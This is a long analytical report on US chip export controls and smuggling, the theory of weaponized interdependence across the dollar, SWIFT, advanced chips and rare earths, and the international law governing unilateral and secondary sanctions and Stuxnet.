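When BIS listed Huawei, it had to name the company's foreign affiliates one by one, and by August 2020 it had listed 152 of them. Unlisted affiliates did not face the same licence requirements. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule to close this gap. The rule extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies. Their stakes are added together, so 30% held by one listed company and 20% held by another would be enough, as the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains.

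BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare-earth exports. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it until 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The rule will then take effect unless BIS acts again.

The rule would help most against subsidiaries whose records show who owns them. It would do less against the small front companies that buy goods for Iran, which can name a friend or employee as the owner. The rule also depends on ownership, so it would not automatically cover a company in which a listed company holds only a 40% stake, even if the listed company controls it through its board.

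### Smuggling and penalties

The alleged methods of chip smugglers resemble those Iran's suppliers have used for decades. In 2025 federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. Prosecutors say the ring exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. In 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected to a California company with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, The Korea Times reports.

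The largest publicly known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia. It has bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia since 2023, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. American officials suspect it passed some of them on to Chinese buyers, which Megaspeed denies.

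The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other agencies had wanted it listed for months "but Commerce has the pen", according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a committee of several departments decides on new listings by majority vote, so either the committee never voted on Megaspeed or Commerce had more power than the procedure suggests.

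Some of the largest known penalties fell on companies that sold openly. In April 2023 BIS fined the American manufacturer Seagate $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million hard drives covered by the foreign direct product rule. Its two competitors had stopped selling to Huawei when the rule changed. Such companies are easier to catch than smugglers because they keep proper records and have a business in the United States to protect.

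Outsiders have only a rough idea of how many AI chips are smuggled into China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that the total for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to tell whether enforcement is improving. If the median is about right, BIS approved about six times as many chips for China in the six months to May 2026 as smugglers took there in all of 2024.

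### Do the controls slow China down?

Supporters of the controls point to China's difficulty in making enough chips of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Even 600,000 would be far fewer than the 3.4 million American chips that sellers asked to ship to China in about half a year.

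Some of Huawei's chips also depended on foreign suppliers. John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in December 2025 that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected its next chip to be worse because Huawei would have to rely on Chinese factories (The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). BIS had already tried to close this route in January 2025 by requiring chip factories to do more checks on companies ordering advanced chips.

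Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the controls a failure. He says they made Chinese companies buy from Chinese suppliers and encouraged Beijing to invest in a supply chain that doesn't need foreigners. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to 50% in four years, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that selling American chips to China would give Huawei and others less reason to catch up.

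Huang has an obvious commercial interest. The fall in market share is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a company barred from selling its best products will lose customers even if its competitors have not improved. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called it "a delusion" to think that the H200 would keep China dependent on American chips. China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022, and the ZTE and Huawei cases had given it good reason to continue.

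But the controls probably did help Chinese chipmakers in one way, by giving them customers. A company such as Tencent would presumably rather buy from Nvidia than from Huawei if it could buy as much as it wanted. When it can't, Huawei gets feedback from large users and money to spend on research.

Both sides may therefore be right. The controls seem to have left Chinese companies with fewer and worse chips than they would otherwise have had, but also to have made China's chip industry grow faster. The strongest evidence of a shortage is that Chinese companies have rented chips abroad on a large scale and that smugglers still find buyers. It is harder to say how much the shortage has slowed China's AI research, because companies can also make their software more efficient. The case for the controls depends a lot on timing, because a few years' delay matters more to a government that expects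 those years to decide who leads in AI than to one that expects a long contest.

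## Why control of a chokepoint gives leverage, and how it wears out

In 2005 the United States nearly brought down a bank in Macau just by publishing a proposed rule. Not long before, dozens of governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group had learned how much Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold to Iran, North Korea and Libya despite their export controls. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) helps explain why one government had so much more power over the bank than many had over Khan. It argues that money, information and goods cross borders through networks with a few busy hubs, and that a state with power over a hub can use it to coerce others.

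### Why networks have hubs

A hub saves its users money. In 2016 SWIFT, the bank messaging cooperative, connected about 11,000 financial institutions. If every pair of them had set up its own secure line, they would have needed

11,000 × 10,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 60 million

lines. With SWIFT in the middle, each institution needs one.

Big hubs also tend to pull further ahead of small ones. In a simple model that Farrell and Newman draw on, a newcomer to a network is more likely to link to members that already have many links. If member *i* has *k*ᵢ links, the chance that the newcomer picks it is

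*P*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ / Σ*k*ⱼ

where the sum covers every member. A bank with 300 links therefore gains ten new ones for each one gained by a bank with 30, and the gap between them widens. Real banks don't choose at random, but they do prefer a partner or a service that can reach everyone else. They also find it hard to leave. A bank that moved from SWIFT to a better service would have nobody to write to unless its partners moved too.

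SWIFT's founders were themselves trying to avoid depending on somebody else's hub. In the early 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was developing a messaging system that its American and European competitors feared they would have to use. These competitors set up SWIFT in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. By 2000 nearly all large financial institutions used SWIFT.

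### Watching a hub and closing it

A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards can see every inmate. The state can also shut somebody out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Surveillance came first at SWIFT. The Financial Action Task Force asked for access to its records in 1992, and SWIFT refused, saying that it was like a telephone company and should not hand over its customers' messages. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, and SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a copy in Virginia. American officials could then follow payments between two foreign countries. Farrell explains in Krugman's *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (2026) that he and Newman came across SWIFT while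 studying a transatlantic quarrel over privacy, and that their theory grew out of that work.

A state that closes a hub it was watching loses information, because the excluded party takes its business somewhere less visible. The Treasury can estimate the size of Iran's shadow banking only because so much of the money still passes through New York.

Farrell and Newman set two conditions for either use. The state needs legal or physical authority over the hub and institutions that can exercise that authority. The United States has a Treasury office that can give orders to banks. The EU had authority over SWIFT but could use it only when every member government agreed. On the internet, American agencies collected vast amounts of data from technology companies, but the government had few legal means to make those companies cut anyone off. Several presidents also thought an open internet served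 American interests.

### Dollars, messages and chips

Three of the hubs in the earlier cases differ in who can close them and how soon closing them does damage. About 90% of foreign-exchange transactions involve the dollar, according to Business Standard's *Chokepoints and sanctions*, a review of a book on economic warfare by the former US sanctions official Edward Fishman. In chips, the narrowest chokepoint is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. Farrell's *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026) describes how American pressure on Europe keeps ASML from selling these machines to China. Chip factories are concentrated too. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in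 2019.

| Hub | Concentration | Who has authority | How fast closure hurts | How long a substitute takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar clearing | Dollar in about 90% of currency trades | The United States | Days | One payment can switch to yuan at once; no other currency matches the dollar's wider use |
| Bank messaging (SWIFT) | About 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries (2016) | Belgium and the EU; the United States by threat | Days | Slower channels at once; a comparable network, many years |
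| Advanced chips | One maker of EUV machines; most factories in Taiwan | The Netherlands and Taiwan; the United States through its technology | Months | About three years for Huawei's phone processor; no second maker of EUV machines yet |

How quickly a cutoff hurts depends on what the hub supplies. A bank cannot stockpile dollar payments, so once it loses its New York account, it cannot make the next dollar payment a customer requests. A chip factory can keep running the machines it has, and a data centre can use its existing chips for years. China therefore had time to respond to the chip controls, while Banco Delta Asia had no such time when it was cut off from dollar payments.

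SWIFT is an awkward case for the theory. Farrell and Newman expected that the United States and its allies could close it "so long as they agree", and in 2012 they did agree. But Farrell and Newman also report that SWIFT suspended Iranian banks in 2018 even though the EU objected. The most likely explanation is that US authority over the dollar business of the banks that own SWIFT was enough, without authority over SWIFT itself. If so, a state can use its control of one hub to put pressure on another.

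### Pumps, oil and ships

No single supplier controls the market for vacuum pumps, because companies in many countries make them and a buyer loses little by switching. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tries to get 48 governments to act as a single gatekeeper, but one willing seller outside the group can defeat that effort, as Khan's Malaysian factory did.

Farrell and Newman say that their theory does not apply to markets like oil, which have too many buyers and sellers for anyone to control them at a single point. The sanctions on Iranian oil are consistent with this, because they worked largely through payments and tanker insurance, where a few American banks and European insurers were hard to avoid.

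Shipping has chokepoints, such as canals and large ports. But the government that has intelligence about a shipment often has no authority over the vessel, so it needs help from the flag state or the port state.

Force can take the place of legal authority, as Iran showed when it closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. About 20% of the world's oil and gas had passed through the strait (Froman 2026, *America is risking its biggest asset*). By October, Gulf producers were sending about 40% of the region's crude by other routes, up from 17% before the war. Froman, a former US trade representative, thinks Iran has pressed its advantage too far. But the pipelines on these other routes are within range of Iranian missiles, and much of the region's oil still has no route except the strait.

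### Building around the dollar

Farrell and Newman predicted in 2019 that using hubs as weapons would drive others away, but only once staying cost more than leaving. Put simply, a country has reason to leave a hub if

*q* × *D* > *S*

where *q* is the chance that somebody shuts it out, *D* is the damage that would do, and *S* is the cost of switching. For Iran, *q* is close to 1. For Japan it is tiny. Sanctions on a few hostile governments therefore give most countries little reason to leave, while threats against allies and large trading partners give them much more. In payments, *S* also depends on what everyone else does, since an alternative network with few members is not much use.

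Russia began building its own bank messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians talked of cutting it off from SWIFT over Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin said that year that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". China opened CIPS, a system for clearing cross-border payments in yuan, in 2015. CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, or roughly $24 trillion. CHIPS, the main private clearing system for large dollar payments, handles about $1.8 trillion a day, so it clears the same amount in about two weeks. Many banks that use CIPS still send their instructions over SWIFT.

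Trade in yuan has grown faster. Companies settled about a quarter of China's goods trade in yuan in 2023, up from about 18% the year before. Russian officials say more than 90% of their country's trade with China is now in yuan and roubles. But a yuan payment still needs a Chinese bank, and most large Chinese banks have dollar business to lose. In 2024 some of them refused payments from Russia, even in yuan, after the United States threatened foreign banks that helped Russia's war industry.

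China's government has become more interested in reducing this exposure. In an essay translated by the Israeli newspaper Globes, Edward Fishman (2026) notes that President Xi Jinping has called for the yuan to become a reserve currency, one that other countries' central banks hold as savings. Chinese regulators have also urged banks to buy fewer American bonds. Fishman adds that Xi has long been cautious about the yuan's international use.

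None of this has visibly weakened the dollar's overall position. In surveys by the Bank for International Settlements, the dollar was on one side of 88% of currency trades in 2004 and 89% in 2025. However, that overall share matters more to Washington's general influence than to nonproliferation, because a country with a weapons programme needs only a few banks and refineries that can operate without the dollar. Iran has had those since at least 2012.

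### China's rare-earth controls

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, missile guidance and some chips. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also produced 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in power electronics and radio chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025).

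China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in apparent retaliation for new American chip controls. In April 2025, during a tariff fight, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Within weeks, purchasing managers in North America, Europe and East Asia were scrambling for supplies, according to *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025).

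On 9 October 2025 China went further and claimed control over goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of its value, or if its maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology (Antena 3, *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, 2025; Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025). A German pump worth $10,000 would have needed a licence if it contained more than $10 worth of Chinese rare earths. The method closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule and limits on controlled content, though China's threshold was far lower. China also ruled out licences for military users.

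President Trump threatened a 100% tariff in reply. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month, and in November China suspended the October rules for a year. As part of the same deal, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies (Clark Hill, *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls*, 2025). China had not yet applied its claim over foreign-made goods, so nobody knows whether it could have enforced that claim. Checking for a few dollars' worth of metal in products all over the world would have been very hard without manufacturers' cooperation.

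China extended the suspension on 9 November 2026, but only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Affiliates Rule is due to return on the same date. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has separately suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January. The ban on sales to the American military and the licensing system of April 2025 remain in force. American officials complain that China is not delivering what it promised, and rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026).

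Rare earths show that a state can control a chokepoint without a network of the kind Farrell and Newman describe. China dominates refining because it built the plants and sells cheaply, and a magnet maker gains nothing from using the same refinery as everyone else. This kind of leverage should wear out sooner than leverage from a network, because a buyer who finds another refinery can switch even if nobody else does. Mint's *Hormuz is just one of many chokepoints* calls chokepoints that rest on network effects "sticky".

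Even after a cutoff pushes a country to find other suppliers, replacing the old one can take years. After China reportedly cut off supplies to Japan in 2010, Japan paid for new mining and refining elsewhere, but it took about a decade to reduce China's share of its rare-earth imports from around 90% to around 60%. Froman writes that the Trump administration says it has approved more than $40 billion of critical-minerals deals since January 2025. Those deals may add a lot of refining capacity by the 2030s, but they do little for factories that need magnets now.

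### The critics, and what Farrell and Newman say now

Farrell and Newman anticipated some of the criticism in their 2019 article, which cites the political scientist Daniel Drezner's argument that American power over these networks is most likely to fail if allies defect. European governments control some of the hubs and, unlike Iran and North Korea, could perhaps build others. The chip controls depend on allies even more than the banking sanctions do. An ASML vice-president, asked about being a chokepoint, told the New Yorker, "I don't want to be choked." Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would also stop ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron from selling China their older lithography and chipmaking equipment.

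Froman objects that every use of a chokepoint makes other countries work harder to escape it, so governments should use chokepoints sparingly. This is probably right, but the advice is hard to follow because, as Mint's columnist points out, nobody knows how much use is too much.

Other critics doubt that the pressure works even while the hub lasts. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on the lessons of Cold War export controls by the West for controls on China, notes that scholars have long doubted whether economic sanctions work. Business Standard's reviewer observes that neither Iran nor Russia gave up the policies the United States objected to. Washington also limited its pressure on Russian oil because it did not want prices to rise at home. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network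 to gain "a bargaining advantage", but a government with that advantage can still fail to get what it wants.

China's experience in 2025 suggests that coercion can succeed when the demand is easy to meet. Its rare-earth controls helped push the United States into lowering its tariffs and shelving the Affiliates Rule within months. China wanted Trump to reverse measures that he had only just adopted and could undo with a signature, whereas the United States wanted Iran to give up a nuclear programme that had taken decades to build. The critics' point also matters less when the aim is denial. A bank that refuses to handle payments for centrifuge parts makes them harder to buy, even if Iran's leaders never change their minds.

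Farrell and Newman have become more worried about the use of chokepoints. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell says their 2025 essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, argued that the United States had to adapt to a world in which others have chokepoints too, and that the Trump administration was "hopelessly ill-suited" to the job. According to Farrell's website, *The Chokepoint Trap* (2026), written with Yeling Tan, warns that the search for economic security will end in "geopolitical calamity". He writes that when every government tries to use chokepoints, all governments become less secure.

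This is a fair description of the United States and China since 2024, with American chip controls and Chinese mineral bans. It applies less well to Iran and North Korea, which have few hubs of their own to close, though Hormuz is a large exception. Mint reports that Fishman expects economic warfare to fade as chokepoints weaken over a decade or so. That seems plausible for rare earths, but the surveys show no sign that the dollar's leverage has begun to decline.

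## Whether these measures are lawful

A government that controls a chokepoint can act without the Security Council, but the action may still be illegal. Few of the resulting disputes go to court, because an international court can generally hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction. The law on these measures therefore comes from a small number of judgments, some treaties and a lot of argument between governments.

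### What "primary" responsibility means

Article 24 of the UN Charter gives the Security Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security. Russia and China declared in 2016 that states can defeat the purpose of Council sanctions by adding their own. Their argument is reasonable. Article 41 lists economic measures, such as cutting trade and communications, among the Council's tools. Russia and China also voted for resolution 1929 as a package without an oil ban. If other states can add one anyway, a veto protects the target much less.

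The opposing argument starts from the word "primary", which implies that others have some responsibility too. The International Court of Justice called the Council's responsibility "primary, not exclusive" in a 1962 advisory opinion, although it was discussing the powers of the General Assembly, not those of individual states. The Charter also bans force except in self-defence or with the Council's authority, but it has no similar ban on refusing to trade. Brazil proposed one at the UN's founding conference in 1945, and the other delegates rejected it.

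Regional organisations are a harder case, because Article 53 requires them to get the Council's permission for "enforcement action". In 1960 the Organization of American States imposed economic sanctions on the Dominican Republic. The Soviet Union wanted the Council to approve the sanctions, which would have implied that they needed its approval. The United States replied that only the use of force needed approval, and the Council took note of the sanctions without approving them.

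The second reading seems right. Only the Council can order every state to act or authorise force beyond self-defence, but neither power stops a state from choosing its own trading partners. A resolution that omits an oil ban does not forbid one. Critics of the American sanctions of 2018 had a better case, because resolution 2231 "calls upon" states not to undermine the nuclear deal, though lawyers disagree about whether that phrase creates a legal duty.

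### Votes in the General Assembly

Most UN members take the stricter view. In December 2025 the General Assembly urged governments to eliminate economic measures "not authorized by relevant organs of the UN" or inconsistent with international law, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures* covers a June 2025 vote, and the United Nations also published the count for a 2024 committee vote on sanctions and human rights. The Assembly votes every year on the American embargo against Cuba. The United Nations published the counts for 2024 and 2025, and AP's *UN condemns US economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out* reports the latest vote.

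| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Human rights and unilateral measures (committee) | 127 | 55 | 0 |
| June 2025 | International day against unilateral measures | 116 | 51 | 6 |
| December 2025 | Economic coercion of developing countries | 127 | 14 | 38 |
| 2024 | Embargo on Cuba | 187 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | Embargo on Cuba | 165 | 7 | 12 |
| 28 October 2026 | Embargo on Cuba | 130 | 17 | 25 |

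Opposition on the general question is steadier than it appears in the table. In each of the first three votes, 52 to 57 states opposed the text or abstained.

Assembly resolutions like these do not bind anyone. Lawyers sometimes use them as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because most states follow a practice and believe the law requires it. They are weak evidence here, because the states that impose most of the sanctions do not support the resolutions, and some supporters also restrict trade for political reasons. On 1 October 2026, China spoke for 28 countries, including Russia, Egypt and Iran, against unilateral measures and secondary sanctions, according to Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026). At the time, China was still refusing to sell certain minerals to the American military.

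The fall in the Cuba vote is also weak evidence about the law. AP attributes it to an American lobbying campaign. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were among the states that switched to abstaining, according to Bloomberg's *US Wins Over 23 More Countries in UN Vote Against Cuba Embargo*. But UA.News' *UN General Assembly calls on US to lift Cuba embargo* (2026) reports that the EU still objected to the embargo's effect on companies outside the United States.

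### The right to stop trading

The main judgment on economic pressure comes from a case about the war in Nicaragua in the 1980s. The United States armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and mined the country's ports. It also stopped economic aid, cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and, in May 1985, imposed a full trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that the economic measures together amounted to unlawful intervention in its affairs.

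The International Court of Justice, the UN's court, ruled in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that the United States acted unlawfully by mining Nicaragua's harbors and supporting the contras. But it did not find that US economic measures breached the customary rule against intervention. It held that a state is "not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to.

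Under this rule, Germany can refuse to license vacuum pumps for Iran, and the EU can stop buying Iranian oil. Lawyers call this retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. It needs no legal justification, so Germany does not have to prove that Iran did anything wrong. That makes the rule useful against India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. The court also noted that only rules a state has accepted can limit its weapons, so the two countries broke no nonproliferation treaty by building theirs. Other governments could still refuse to sell them reactors.

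Nicaragua's lawyers had conceded that some of the measures were lawful individually, and the court gave hardly any reasons for rejecting the argument that they became unlawful together. The embargo also covered only trade between the United States and Nicaragua. The judgment is therefore good authority that a state may cut off its own trade with another country, but much weaker authority that it may try to stop other states from trading with that country.

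An NPT member that cannot buy nuclear equipment has one argument under the treaty, which is that Article IV promises members "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment for peaceful use. But the word "possible" gives suppliers some discretion, and the same article makes the right to peaceful technology conditional on keeping the promise not to build weapons.

### When a state breaks its own obligations

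Some sanctions do more than end voluntary trade. In 2012 the EU froze the assets of Iran's central bank, and many lawyers think customary law protects a foreign central bank's property. If they are right, the EU needed a justification for the freeze.

The usual one is that the freeze was a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under articles 49 to 53, a countermeasure must

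- aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it, and be reversible as far as possible
- involve no force and no breach of fundamental human rights
- be proportionate to the injury
- follow a demand to comply and an offer to negotiate, except for urgent steps
- end when the other state complies.

A freeze can meet the first condition, because the EU can release the money later. Confiscating and spending the money would be much harder to defend.

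The articles give this right to an "injured" state, and it is not obvious which state Iran injures by hiding uranium from inspectors. In the Nicaragua case, the United States said it was responding to Nicaraguan attacks on El Salvador and other neighbours. The court held that such acts could justify proportionate countermeasures only by the victims, not by a third state. The ruling mainly concerned the use of force, so lawyers still argue about whether it also rules out a third state's economic countermeasures.

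The commission could not settle whether states that are not injured may take countermeasures, so it left the question to later practice. Article 54 only preserves whatever right these states have to take "lawful measures". Supporters point to 1998, when European governments suspended flights by Yugoslavia's airline over the repression in Kosovo, despite their aviation treaties. They can also cite the freeze on Russia's central bank reserves since 2022. Opponents answer that this lets powerful states judge their own disputes, a concern illustrated by the quarrel over snapback.

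A more promising argument for acting against Iran is that its breach of the NPT injures every other member. Under article 42 of the same articles, a state counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, and the commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example. If Iran secretly builds a bomb, it becomes much more dangerous for its neighbours to keep their promise not to build one.

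Iran could reply that dealing with breaches is the job of the IAEA and the Security Council. The Nicaragua judgment offers some support for this. The United States had complained that Nicaragua's government broke promises to the Organization of American States, including one to hold free elections. The court held that these were only political pledges, and that the organisation alone could monitor them. But the NPT is a binding treaty between states, so the comparison is limited. Proportionality may be a greater difficulty, since freezing a central bank's assets seems an excessive response to a few unexplained uranium traces.

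### Rules for foreigners

A state normally needs a link to the people or conduct it regulates. The least controversial links are territory and nationality. Many states also accept a link based on effects, which lets a government regulate conduct abroad that does substantial harm at home. In the Lotus case of 1927, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice gave states wide freedom to make laws about events abroad, provided that they did not enforce them on another state's territory. Most lawyers now think such laws also require a real connection between the state and what it regulates.

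When two New York banks process a dollar payment, the payment has a territorial link to the United States. A foreign bank that removes an Iranian customer's name from the payment instruction deceives an American bank in New York, and the United States can probably punish that lawfully. Critics call the link artificial when the buyer, the seller and the goods are all foreign, but the foreign banks chose to use American accounts.

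Now suppose the Malaysian manufacturer sells pumps to the Hong Kong front company for Malaysian ringgit. The sale has no link to US territory or nationals, and any effect on the United States is remote. American officials can still defend a secondary sanction by arguing that they are only refusing to deal with the manufacturer, not regulating it, and that the court recognised the right to refuse in 1986. Malaysia could answer that the United States is using access to its market to decide whom Malaysians may trade with, a decision that belongs to Malaysia.

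How defensible these measures are depends largely on the penalty. Washington can decide whom American banks serve, so closing a foreign bank's New York account is easier to defend than fining or prosecuting the bank for a sale with no American connection. Malaysia's complaint still has force, because Washington threatens to close accounts in order to make foreigners obey a rule it could not impose on them directly.

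The foreign direct product rule is more open to legal challenge, because the United States claims to regulate the foreign factory. It tried something similar in 1982, when it barred European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality and do not give a state authority over the foreigners who hold them. That September, a Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver seismic sensors bound for the Soviet Union, despite the American ban. The United States lifted the controls two months later.

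Defenders of the current rule say that a factory which buys American machines accepts the conditions attached to them. They can also appeal to the protective principle, under which a state may punish foreigners abroad for acts that threaten its security, such as forging its currency. The first argument works fairly well for TSMC, which bought the machines, but badly for a Malaysian data centre that buys a finished Huawei chip and never dealt with an American supplier. The second argument depends on treating an advanced chip as a security threat whoever buys it, which is very different from punishing someone for forging currency.

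### The Blocking Statute in court

The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 and added the American sanctions on Iran to it in 2018. A German case then tested how far the statute protected an Iranian customer. Telekom Deutschland supplied phone and internet services to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. After the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list in 2018, Telekom ended all its contracts with the bank early, without giving reasons. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued, and a Hamburg court asked the EU's highest court how to apply the statute.

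The answers are in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021):

- The ban on complying with the American laws applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything.
- A company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if it appears to be obeying American sanctions, it has to prove that it had another motive.
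- A national court may cancel the termination, but only if this does not cause the company disproportionate economic loss.

The second answer helps the bank, because only Telekom knows why it ended the contracts. The third limits that help by requiring the Hamburg court to weigh the statute's purpose against Telekom's likely losses in America, and to consider whether the company had asked the European Commission for an exemption, which apparently it had not. Companies with more American business can more easily claim disproportionate loss, and they also have more reason to fear the United States, so the statute gives Iranian customers the least protection against the companies most likely to drop them.

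The court described the American laws on the EU's list as breaches of international law. That is the EU's legal position and does not bind the United States. The EU has also been inconsistent. It repeated its objection to extraterritorial sanctions in the Cuba debate of October 2026, two months after welcoming an American campaign against Iran that relies on them.

### Treaties and trade law

A state can give up its freedom to stop trading by signing a treaty. The United States and Nicaragua had a 1956 friendship and commerce treaty that either could end with a year's notice. The United States gave notice on the day it announced the embargo, and imposed it without waiting out the year. The court found that the embargo broke the treaty, but that the sugar cut and the end of aid did not.

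The United States could not rely on the treaty's exception for measures "necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The International Court of Justice noted that the exception did not refer to what a party "considers necessary", so the judges could decide for themselves whether a measure was necessary. They saw no evidence that policies the United States had criticised for four years had become a threat in May 1985.

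Iran had a similar agreement with the United States, the 1955 Treaty of Amity, and sued under it in July 2018. That October the court ordered the United States, as an interim measure, to remove obstacles to Iranian purchases of food, medicine and parts for aircraft safety. The same day, the United States announced that it was leaving the treaty. In 2021 the court decided that it could hear the case, which was still pending in 2025.

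Iran can argue that the 2018 sanctions were not "necessary", because the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal. The United States lost on similar reasoning in 1986. The United States can reply that the treaty exempts measures relating to nuclear material, and that its guarantee of free commerce covers only trade between the two countries. The second reply matters more, because most of the damage came from companies in other countries. Even if Iran won on every point, the ruling would not cover the 2026 sanctions, because the treaty ended in October 2019.

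China, unlike Iran, belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid members to restrict exports except by taxing them. The security exception lets a member take action that *it considers* necessary, and the words "it considers" were missing from Nicaragua's treaty. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

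In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine challenged Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail. Russia and the United States both argued that a WTO panel could not review a government's claim about its own security. The panel disagreed, ruling that it would decide for itself whether an emergency existed and that the measure had to be at least a plausible way of protecting the security interest. Russia still won because its conflict with Ukraine clearly qualified as an emergency. In December 2022, another panel rejected a US claim that events in Hong Kong amounted to such an emergency.

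China filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls that same month, but by 2025 the case had not gone beyond consultations. The United States would probably do better to argue that chip exports supply China's armed forces "directly or indirectly" than to claim an emergency. That argument became harder to make once the US government approved large chip sales to China and asked for a share of the revenue. A ruling might not change much, because the losing side can block it by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has lacked judges since 2019.

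### Damage by computer code

The Tallinn Manual is a study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Its director, Michael Schmitt, told The Washington Times (2013) that its experts unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force. The manual treats an operation that injures people or damages objects as a use of force, and Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges. The experts split on whether Stuxnet was also an "armed attack".

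The difference between an armed attack and a lesser use of force matters because the Charter allows self-defence only against an armed attack. Iran might have had a right to answer Stuxnet with force if it was an armed attack, but was otherwise limited to peaceful responses. In the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium*, Schmitt explains that the test for an armed attack is an operation's "scale and effects", a standard from the Nicaragua judgment, and that most states reserve the term for the gravest uses of force. The United States, however, treats every use of force as an armed attack. If it helped to build Stuxnet, then by its own reading it may have given Iran a right of self-defence.

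Stuxnet could reasonably be classed as an armed attack or as a lesser use of force. The International Court of Justice recognized in 1986 that some uses of force are not armed attacks, and gave a mere border incident as an example. Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, and commandos who broke in and did the same could hardly deny that they had attacked Iran. But Stuxnet is not known to have hurt anyone, and the plant went on producing more enriched uranium.

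Countermeasures cannot involve force, so the only legal justification left to the attackers was self-defence against an attack that Iran had not yet made. Some lawyers accept self-defence of this kind if the attack is imminent, but Iran was not making weapons-grade uranium at the time. In the Nicaragua case, the judges rejected the American claim of necessity partly because El Salvador had beaten back the main rebel offensive months before the United States acted. Courts that are this strict about timing are unlikely to accept a bomb that might exist years later as grounds for self-defence.

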